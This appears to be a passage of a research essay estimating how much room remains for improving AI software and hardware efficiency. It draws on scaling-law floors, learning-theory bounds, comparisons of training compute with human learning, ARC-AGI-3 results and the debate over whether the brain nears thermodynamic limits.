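The gains are larger on larger problems. In the sorting table, merge sort hardly beats bubble sort on five items but beats it by a factor of 26,000 on a million. Eth and Davidson summarise the survey's results for very large datasets, which are closer to those used in AI. Even at that scale, nearly half of the families show almost no gain. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years on average, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

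A family of algorithms can stop improving because it has reached its mathematical limit, as sorting has, or because nobody has found a better method yet. The record of improvements looks the same in both cases. In September 2026, the matrix multiplication records seemed to have plateaued at an exponent of 2.371, but the next large improvement came a month later. Exact algorithms are also an imperfect guide to machine learning, where an approximate answer is usually good enough and researchers can change the problem as well as the method.

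### The unpredictable part of text

Learning also has a lower limit on error. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law includes this limit as E, the irreducible loss, which they estimated at 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the estimate to 1.82. Loss is measured in natural logarithms, so a predictor with a loss of 1.82 has the same average uncertainty as a choice among e^1.82, or about six, equally likely tokens.

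The correction, which came from re-examining the same experiments, was small compared with E but removed more than a third of the apparent room for improvement. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above the floor with the original constants (A = 406, a = 0.34, B = 411 and b = 0.28) and about 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. Nobody has measured E directly, and its value comes from extending a curve far beyond the largest model in the experiments.

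Better software can shrink the penalties for a small model (A) and for limited training (B) or raise the exponents, and even modest changes greatly reduce the compute needed. If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training, the corrected law implies that the loss above E falls in proportion to compute^(−0.178). Halving both A and B would therefore achieve the same loss with about 49 times less compute. By the same formula, Forethought's 12 OOMs of better software would cut Chinchilla's loss above E by a factor of about 140. Some loss above E would remain, so the law does not rule out gains of that size, though it gives no reason to think they are achievable.

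Software cannot remove randomness inherent in the text, but the fitted E may include more than that randomness. The models used for the fit had a context of only about two thousand tokens, so they could not use an earlier chapter to predict a later reference to it. Models with a longer context could predict some of these references, which would lower the fitted E. The floor also depends on the choice of text, which counts as software here.

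A model whose loss is close to E can still have much to learn. For example, a text might give a very large number and then its prime factors. The factors follow from the number, so they add nothing to the true irreducible loss, but predicting them requires solving a hard mathematical problem. Such passages are so rare that a model could fail on all of them and hardly raise its average loss.

### How many examples a learner needs

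The counting argument for sorting also works for learning. Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among 2^100 candidates, and each example gives a yes-or-no answer. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so no learner can guarantee finding the right rule with fewer than 100 examples, no matter how much it computes.

A second formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, if the examples are random and one of the candidate rules is correct:

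m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate allowed on new cases, and δ is the risk of ending up with a rule that has a higher error rate. A rule that is wrong more often than ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting all m examples. With enough examples, it becomes unlikely that any such rule fits them all, so the learner can choose any rule that does. With 2^100 candidates and both ε and δ at 1%, about 7,400 examples are enough.

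Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If it can narrow the candidates to 2^10 before it starts, about 1,150 examples are enough, and the minimum falls from 100 to 10. Nobody knows how many rules a learner has to choose between in language or science, so neither bound can be applied there. The formulas also cover only the number of examples, not the computation needed to find the right rule. Checking 2^100 rules one by one would take about 1e30 tests.

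In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that needs no such list of candidates. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L), so that simpler explanations count for more. It predicts the next item by a weighted vote of these programs, then discards those that were wrong.

If a K-bit program produces a string of zeros and ones, this learner makes at most K mistakes in predicting it, however long the string. Whenever the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The true program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−K), so the remaining weight can halve at most K times.

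But no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Some programs never produce their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. Versions with a limit on program length and running time exist, but there are about 1e301 programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try. The value of K also depends on the programming language, because a pattern can be short to describe in one language and long in another. Solomonoff's result is therefore a benchmark for sample efficiency, but it doesn't show how much computation a practical learner needs, which sets the ceiling on training efficiency.

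### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over every possible pattern of answers, all learners are equally good on cases they have not seen. People who doubt that any general learner can be much better than another often cite this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are eight possible cases, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen five of them. The other three can have 2^3 = 8 combinations of answers. If all eight combinations are equally likely, any way of guessing gets 1.5 of the three right on average, the same as flipping a coin.

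The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out an AI that outdoes humans across the board, though they are often misread that way. A system that is better at some things would have to be worse at others only if every pattern were equally likely in the world, and almost all possible patterns are noise. With inputs of 20 bits, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign yes or no to every input. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 of them, or less than one in 2^48,000, have a description shorter than a million bits. If real problems were drawn at random from that set, nobody could learn anything from experience. People do learn, so the problems they face have structure, and one learner can exploit it better than another on every problem that anyone cares about.

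The theorem does rule out learning without assumptions. Any learner, human or artificial, does well only where its built-in assumptions fit the world, so improving software partly means giving it better assumptions.

### Limits on practical AI

The limits on information constrain real systems most directly. No training method can teach a model a fact that its data neither contain nor imply, and no model can predict the random part of a text. These limits apply to people as well.

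For some problems, the data determine the answer, but finding it takes too much computation. A few messages encrypted with a modern cipher, together with the originals, are usually enough to determine the key, yet no published method can find it in a practical amount of time. This difficulty is assumed, not proved, and even widely held assumptions of this sort may be wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI has released a claimed proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis holds that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly, and hundreds of papers depend on it. The scientists who proposed it are among the experts now examining the claimed proof.

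No known theorem places the ceiling near present AI systems or near humans. This is weaker evidence of room for improvement than it may seem, because lower bounds are so hard to prove that a low ceiling could exist without anyone having found a proof. OpenAI's November paper illustrates the difficulty. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), relaying a New Scientist report, the paper also shows that when Boolean circuits, the networks of simple logic gates that make up a chip, check a list for repeats, the number of steps grows faster than the list. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound like this since the early 1970s, but all earlier lower bounds for problems of this type had grown only in line with the input. Mathematicians have not formally reviewed the new bound, though Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University is confident that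 it is correct.

Ryan Williams of MIT calls the method a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation, so more lower bounds may follow. Applying it to AI would be harder than applying it to lists, because a proof needs an exact definition of the task, and nobody has one for learning to do what a human expert can do.

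## How AI training compares with human learning

The largest AI training runs use hundreds of times more computation than the 1e24 FLOP usually estimated for human lifetime learning. That suggests AI learns less efficiently than humans, but the estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and a newborn's brain may already contain much of what AI has to learn from scratch.

### From the brain's speed to a lifetime of learning

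The estimate multiplies a rate of computation by a length of time. The rate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Carlsmith (2020) wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to predict when AI could do human tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, if it had the right software.

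Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so Carlsmith used four indirect methods to estimate their computing power. One method counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and on average a signal crosses each of them between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain would take 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second.

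Another method starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Of the other two, one uses the brain's energy supply, which limits how much computing it can do, and the other uses the amount of communication between its neurons. Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough. He sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 1e21.

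Over about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, a rate of 1e15 FLOP per second gives a total of 1e24 FLOP. The exact age affects this total far less than the rate does. Stopping at 18 would lower it by less than half. The table compares the possible totals with the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At about 5e26 FLOP, its training run is the largest for which Epoch AI has published an estimate.

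| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Lifetime learning (FLOP) | Grok 4's training as a multiple of a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 50,000 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 500 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 5 |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | 0.0005 |

On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 human upbringings. If the brain performs 1e17 operations per second, it took as much as five, and at 1e21, a single upbringing would take far more computation than Grok 4 did. These ratios would measure a gap in efficiency only if Grok 4 were as capable as an educated adult. But it knows far more than any person about most subjects and is less reliable than an expert in many of them.

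Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much computing power would probably be enough, and the minimum may be much lower. A program that worked differently from the brain might do the same tasks with less.

### Where four and five orders of magnitude come from

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares human learning with the training of a future AI system that could take over all the work of AI researchers. It assumes that training this system would take 1e28 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude more than the estimate of 1e24 FLOP for human learning. It also assumes that the finished system would do as much as a human expert with the same amount of computation.

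Forethought widens this to a range of two to six OOMs to allow for uncertainty about both the brain and the training run. But uncertainty about the brain's computing rate alone could account for that whole range, because 1e17 FLOP per second gives a gap of two OOMs and 1e13 gives six. If the training run is uncertain too, the range should be wider.

The Forethought note that estimates 12 OOMs of total room for software uses a gap of five OOMs. It assumes that GPT-6's training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.9e21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1e25 for GPT-4, an increase by a factor of about 11,000. Applying that factor again gives about 2e29 FLOP for GPT-6, which the note rounds to 1e29.

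In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". They derive this figure in a footnote rather than measuring it in existing models, and they use the same hypothetical GPT-6 and the same 1e24 FLOP for a human as the Forethought note, which MacAskill co-wrote. The agreement between the two works therefore adds no evidence, and an error in the human figure would shift all these estimates.

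OpenAI later released a real GPT-6, in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of the computation used to train it or any other leading closed model from 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026, and would pass 1e28 in mid-2027 and 1e29 around the start of 2029. GPT-6 therefore probably used much less than the 1e29 FLOP assigned to it in the earlier calculation.

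The gap between AI training and human learning depends on how much computation an AI system needs to match a human expert, which nobody will know until a system does it. The gap would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude if a training run of 3e27 FLOP were enough, and six if it took 1e30 FLOP.

The assumption that a computation in an AI system is as useful as one in a brain matters just as much, and Forethought says it could be wrong in either direction. Suppose a finished model needs ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work. To match the brain's computation, its developer would need an equally capable model a tenth of the size. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason from the scaling law that halving the computation needed to run a model of a given ability takes about four times as much effective compute in training. A tenfold reduction would then take a hundredfold increase, and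 a gap of four OOMs would become six. If the model needed only a tenth of the brain's computation, the gap would shrink to two.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

The gap in data looks larger and is easier to measure. A child hears around 100 million words by the age of 13. LLaMA-3 8B was trained on about 11 trillion words, roughly 110,000 times as many. Even Chinchilla, from 2022, was trained on about 10,000 times as many words as a child hears.

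Those models also learned things that no child knows, so the ratio overstates how much text a model needs to learn what a child learns. The BabyLM challenge, a contest that Alex Warstadt and other language researchers started in 2023, limits models to about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants can train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version.

In the first round, the winning entry scored higher overall than models trained on trillions of words. But the tests mostly covered grammar and the understanding of short passages, and a model can learn which sentences are grammatical from far less text than it needs to answer questions about history or write a working program. The contest shows that much of the data gap disappears for grammar, but not how much would disappear for knowledge and reasoning.

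The second round, in 2024, showed where some of the data efficiency came from. The best entry combined two training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. The organisers also found a strong relationship across entries between average score and the computation used in training. Entrants could get more out of scarce text by training on it repeatedly. For 2025 the organisers limited this to ten passes.

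All of these models used very little computation compared with the brain. A model with 100 million parameters takes about 8e16 FLOP to read 100 million words once, using the rule of 6 × N × D. A hundred passes take about 8e18 FLOP, around 100,000 times less than the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. BabyLM therefore hasn't tested whether a learner with as much computation as a brain could learn what a teenager knows from as many words as a teenager has encountered. Today's large models don't test this either, because they use much more text than a person does.

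Children also learn from much more than words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so at that rate one eye has sent the brain about 6e14 bits. The 15 trillion tokens of LLaMA-3 8B, at about four letters each, come to 5e14 bits. Counted this way, the child has had as much data as the model. Forethought instead counts one data point per second, which gives only 1e9 data points in 30 years of human learning. The two counts differ so much because nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye is useful for learning, and most of it repeats what the child saw a moment before.

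Two observations suggest that vision doesn't explain most of the gap. Children who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason. And in the 2024 BabyLM contest's track for models trained on both images and text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. The second observation is weak evidence, because current methods may just make poor use of images. Neither observation covers touch, movement or conversation. A child can drop a cup to see what happens or ask what a word means, while a model in ordinary training is given whatever text comes next.

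### Whether evolution did the pretraining

The most common objection to comparing AI training with human learning is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have already shaped a newborn's brain. On this view, an AI training run should be compared with evolution plus a lifetime, and childhood corresponds only to the adjustments developers make at the end of training, which take little compute.

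Counting evolution as part of human learning would reverse the result. Ajeya Cotra, whose AI forecasts are the source of the 1e24 figure that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, also estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed about 1e41 FLOP. That is 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4's training used.

But evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, which Forethought puts at no more than about 1e9 bits. The full sequence is larger, at 6e9 bits (3 billion letters at two bits each), though most of it seems to do little. The brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so even the full sequence has less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses and cannot specify their individual strengths. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 1.1e12 bits, nearly 200 times as much as the entire genome. Evolution therefore could not have passed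 on a trained network of that kind.

A billion bits could still hold the layout of the brain, the rules by which synapses change, and the drives that make an infant look at faces and listen to speech. It could even hold a small trained network of about 60 million parameters. Some skills are clearly innate, since a foal can stand and walk within hours of birth.

The nearest equivalent to this inheritance in AI is the design of the model and its training method, which also took a long search and a lot of computation to find. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP doesn't include that search. If evolution counts towards the human total, the failed experiments of AI research should count towards the AI total. Neither needs to count when estimating a ceiling, because the effective limit concerns how little computation a learner needs once somebody has found the right method. A human childhood shows that the right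 method can produce an adult mind with about 1e24 FLOP, subject to the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate. The amount of searching evolution needed is a reason to think that the method may be hard to find.

Evolution also had no time to prepare us for much of what AI developers care about. Writing is about 5,000 years old and programming less than a century. People learn law, chemistry and Python during their lives, with brains that evolved for other purposes. They inherit a good general method of learning and some useful assumptions about objects, space and other people.

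The objection also applies, in a different form, to models that have finished training. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no change to its parameters. One could therefore compare the training run to evolution, and the model's handling of a new problem to a person's learning during life. On that comparison, the model might match a human. One problem with comparing training to evolution is that a training run fills a model with facts, which an animal's genome is too small to carry. Models also forget what they learn from such examples when the conversation ends, unless they keep notes, whereas a person builds on what they learn for decades. But one can test whether a trained model learns a new task as quickly as a person.

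### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of fast learning

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet founded, built a benchmark for this purpose. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from existing games and from the others in the set.

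The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level it is

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the middle result among the first-time players who completed the level. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A total of 62.7% could come from a system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or from one that played most levels well and failed the rest.

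Some people, but not everyone, can solve each game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That score uses a revised scoring rule. Under the stricter original rule, the top score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

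All of those scores come from tests in which a model can carry forward only what it writes down. On the same day, ARC Prize tested Astra with a different harness (the program that connects a model to the game). It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game, when no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. ARC Prize considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies because it gives every model the same conditions. The second harness seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, because human players keep their train of thought from one move to the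 next.

Several companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, all from November 2026. The page does not list the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches Astra's 99.9%, so these scores are probably comparable to that one and not to the 62.7%. Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

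Astra finished the games efficiently. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. But it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works.

It is less certain how unfamiliar the games still were to these models. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games to train models on. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, it referred to the correct colours for those numbers in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the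 test.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on the newer results using Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having trained on puzzles of the same genre, though he can't tell from his test what Anthropic used. Nobody has published a similar check on Astra, whose lead over people is so large that practice would need to have had a large effect to explain it.

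ARC-AGI-3 measures sample efficiency after training, so it doesn't change the gap of four or five orders of magnitude. The score excludes the computation used to make the model. It also excludes the computation the model uses between moves, because only moves that affect the game count as actions. Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

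The result weakens one argument that AI is far below humans at learning, which is that models need vast experience of everything they do. In small games with fixed rules, the best models now need less experience than people. ARC Prize notes that the real world is more open-ended, and few skills that take a person years to learn can be picked up in a few hundred moves. For those skills, developers still rely on training runs, which still compare unfavourably with the brain on most of Carlsmith's range.

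## Whether the brain is near the physical limits of computation

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If no machine can do the same computation on much less, AI hardware can match the brain's energy efficiency but never greatly exceed it, and more of AI's possible advantage has to come from software. If the brain wastes most of its energy, better hardware could provide much of that advantage.

### Landauer's limit

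To erase a bit, a computer sets a memory cell to 0 regardless of whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost. They gain it as heat. An amount of heat Q adds entropy Q/T to surroundings at temperature T, so erasing one bit must release at least

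Q = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9e-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5e20 erasures, which Forethought rounds to 3e20. To convert this to FLOP, it considers an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which loses 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. At roughly 10 erasures per operation, the limit is 3e19 FLOP per joule. Current chips achieve about 1e13, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 OOMs.

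Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, and if each gate erased one bit, the limit would be more than ten times lower. But Landauer's limit applies only to steps that erase information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, so most of the 6.5 OOMs would need a different technology.

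### The brain on the same scale

At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second, a 20-watt brain gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. The uncertainty in his estimate carries over in full:

| | FLOP per joule | OOMs below 3e19 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 1e13 FLOP per second | 5e11 | 7.8 |
| Current chips | 1e13 | 6.5 |
| Brain at 1e15 FLOP per second | 5e13 | 5.8 |
| Brain at 1e17 FLOP per second | 5e15 | 3.8 |

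The brain could thus be 20 times less efficient than a current chip or 500 times more efficient. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that FLOP may be the wrong measure for a nervous system.

On the middle estimate, and with chips that perform 1e13 FLOP per joule, training Grok 4 would take about 2,500 times as much energy as a human brain uses in 32 years. The training would need 500 times as many operations, and each would use only five times as much energy.

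Landauer's limit also caps how much the brain can compute. Twenty watts can power at most 6e20 of these operations a second. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such a cap is a useful answer to people who think the brain could be doing almost any amount of computation. But he considers it very loose, like using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

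We can compare the brain with Landauer's limit without counting FLOP by looking at energy per bit. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, reports that sending one bit across a synapse takes about 1e5 kT, and that a synapse uses about 5e6 kT to acquire one bit during learning. Landauer's limit is 0.7 kT, so these figures are about five and nearly seven OOMs above it. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* puts the energy for sending one bit at about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier.

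### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, which is close to the middle estimate in the table. Jacob Cannell disputes this in *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post. He compares the brain with the best computer that engineers could realistically build, and concludes that the brain's energy use is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size.

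A bit with an energy of only kT ln 2, or about 0.02 electronvolts, flips at random almost half the time. Cannell estimates that fast, reliable operation takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much.

His argument centres on the energy needed to move signals along wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a bit uses up to 1 electronvolt at every tile it passes through. Sending a bit one millimetre then takes about 100 femtojoules (1e-13 joules), or about 10 with a lower voltage and elaborate error correction. Wires in real chips use similar amounts. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, and at an average of 10 bits a second his formula gives about 1 watt. He adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming that each signal does the work of an 8-bit multiplication. By his count the brain uses about 10 watts in total, so these minimums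 leave it little room to save energy.

Other research supports his emphasis on communication. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a finding that communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. The ratio can be larger in chips. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much.

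The brain avoids much of this energy use because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it. A graphics chip (GPU) has to fetch the strengths from separate memory. Cannell calculates that fetching 1e15 bits over three centimetres, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over such distances, which is about 10,000 times less data.

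Cannell also thinks the brain could have about a tenth of its radius if heat didn't prevent it. A brain that small would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it produced the same power and lost heat only by radiation. A reader objected that blood cools brains and heatsinks cool chips, so the radiation formula doesn't apply, and that shorter wires would use less power. Cannell replied that halving the radius cuts the surface area to a quarter but the energy used in wiring only to a half.

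### The replies and the prize contest

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, argues that a computer can use 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so Landauer's principle still requires it to lose only kT ln 2. Multiplication can also be done digitally, with a thermodynamic minimum under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

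Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, including all brains and commercial chips, which turn all of a bit's energy into heat when they erase it. He agreed that he should state this limitation more carefully. He doubts that reversible computers will be practical, because they would be large, slow and very sensitive to noise. David Wolpert shares some of that doubt, and reports in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* that physicists in his field regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter. He also presumes, from how much energy the brain uses, that evolution has highly optimised it to save energy.

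In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He promised to reward arguments that advanced the debate, whichever side they supported. Cannell added to the prize money, and the contest drew more than 100 comments.

Yudkowsky objected that about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and thousands of ions then flow through the cell membrane. The cell must pump all of them back. He could not see how this process could be within even three OOMs of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit. It stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it during learning. He estimates that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors, or more, to do the same.

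Another commenter questioned whether the multiplication is useful work. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 1e15 FLOP per second, but that doesn't mean the gas is computing anything. Similarly, a synapse may behave like a multiplier, but thinking might need far fewer multiplications than the synapses perform. Cannell said that the same is true of a badly written program on a GPU, and that people still rate the chip by its FLOP. His answer is reasonable for hardware, but it doesn't settle how well the brain uses its synapses.

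The most damaging replies concerned wires. An entrant called spxtr analysed a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. With an input of 1 watt and an output of 94 milliwatts, the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. It would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. The cable is more than two centimetres thick, and Cannell accepts that bulkier ways of sending signals can save energy. But if thicker wires can use less energy than the limit allows, the limit reflects a trade-off between energy and space rather than a law of thermodynamics.

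In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes explains why chip wires use so much energy. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a clear signal. Engineers use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chips use about six orders of magnitude more energy than the wires require. Tiny voltage converters or a different kind of switch could close the gap in principle, but Byrnes doubts that they will reach commercial chips soon. His formula for ordinary wires also gives roughly the same energy as Cannell's tile model, so the model's match with real chips is weak evidence for it.

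Gietelink Oldenziel once gave a talk on Cannell's views, but by the time of the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* he had become much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. However, he called himself a layman and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The contest's four winners, including DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes, received $150 each.

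The critics are right about the physics, and specialists agree. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell's narrower claim about computers of the present kind is more plausible. If today's chips improved 200-fold, they would reach 2e15 FLOP per joule, or 40 times the brain's efficiency on Carlsmith's middle estimate. Hardware of the present kind might therefore become one to two OOMs more energy-efficient than the brain, and any further gain would need technology that nobody has yet made practical.

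An AI system can also use more energy than a brain. Byrnes pointed out during the contest that if an AI needed 1,000 times the brain's power to match a person, its electricity would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage where he lives. Cannell replied that the power use would matter at scale, because 250 million such systems at 20 kilowatts each would use 5 terawatts, which he estimated was more than the world's power production.

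### A frugal brain can be a slow one

Most neurons fire no more than a few hundred times a second, and *Brain Efficiency* puts the upper end at about 1,000. Neural signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Chips run at about a billion cycles a second, and their signals travel at roughly half the speed of light. Both figures are about a million times higher for chips than for neurons.

A computer can run faster without using more energy per operation. Cannell estimates that a machine built like a brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed. It would use the same energy for the whole task, because it would finish in a thousandth of the time. A person whose brain used 10 kilowatts would have to eat about 200,000 kilocalories a day. Unlike a data centre, the brain had to evolve to run on the small amount of energy available from food,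 and in Cannell's view that energy went to a very large network that runs slowly.

Current chips cannot turn all their raw speed into faster thinking. Cannell gives the example of a 2021 GPU that had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. A thousand of these GPUs could hold the network, but they would run a thousand copies at about human speed rather than one copy a thousand times faster. He still expects speed to be the largest advantage of digital minds, ahead of energy efficiency and better software.

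### Efficient hardware and efficient algorithms

Cannell's argument from physics concerns only the energy used per operation, not the number of operations. A chip that worked exactly at Landauer's limit would still make 26,000 times as many comparisons as necessary if it used bubble sort on a million items.

Cannell offers a reason to expect the brain to do well on both. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules over the same period as its synapses and wiring, so success with the hardware suggests success with the algorithm. He also notes that people recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps, and he takes this to be close to the minimum. But each step can involve billions of synapses, so a few steps can still take many operations. Slow neurons also rule out any method that needs thousands of steps in a row, even if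 it would take fewer operations overall. Cannell calls his software argument softer and less quantitative than his hardware one.

Cannell makes an exception for tasks that became important only recently, such as multiplying large numbers. Someone who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses about 6,000 joules of brain energy. With that much energy, a current chip could do the same multiplication about a quadrillion times, even though each of its basic operations probably uses more energy than one of the brain's.

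## Whether human thinking is near the best possible

The brain's energy use reveals little about how well its algorithm turns experience into knowledge and good decisions. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, believes people already do this nearly as well as possible, while Eliezer Yudkowsky believes they fall far short of what is possible. If Chollet is right, most of the possible improvement in AI software would come from catching up with people.

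### Intelligence as a ratio

In posts from March 2026, quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people are wrong to picture it as something like height, which could increase without limit. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical.

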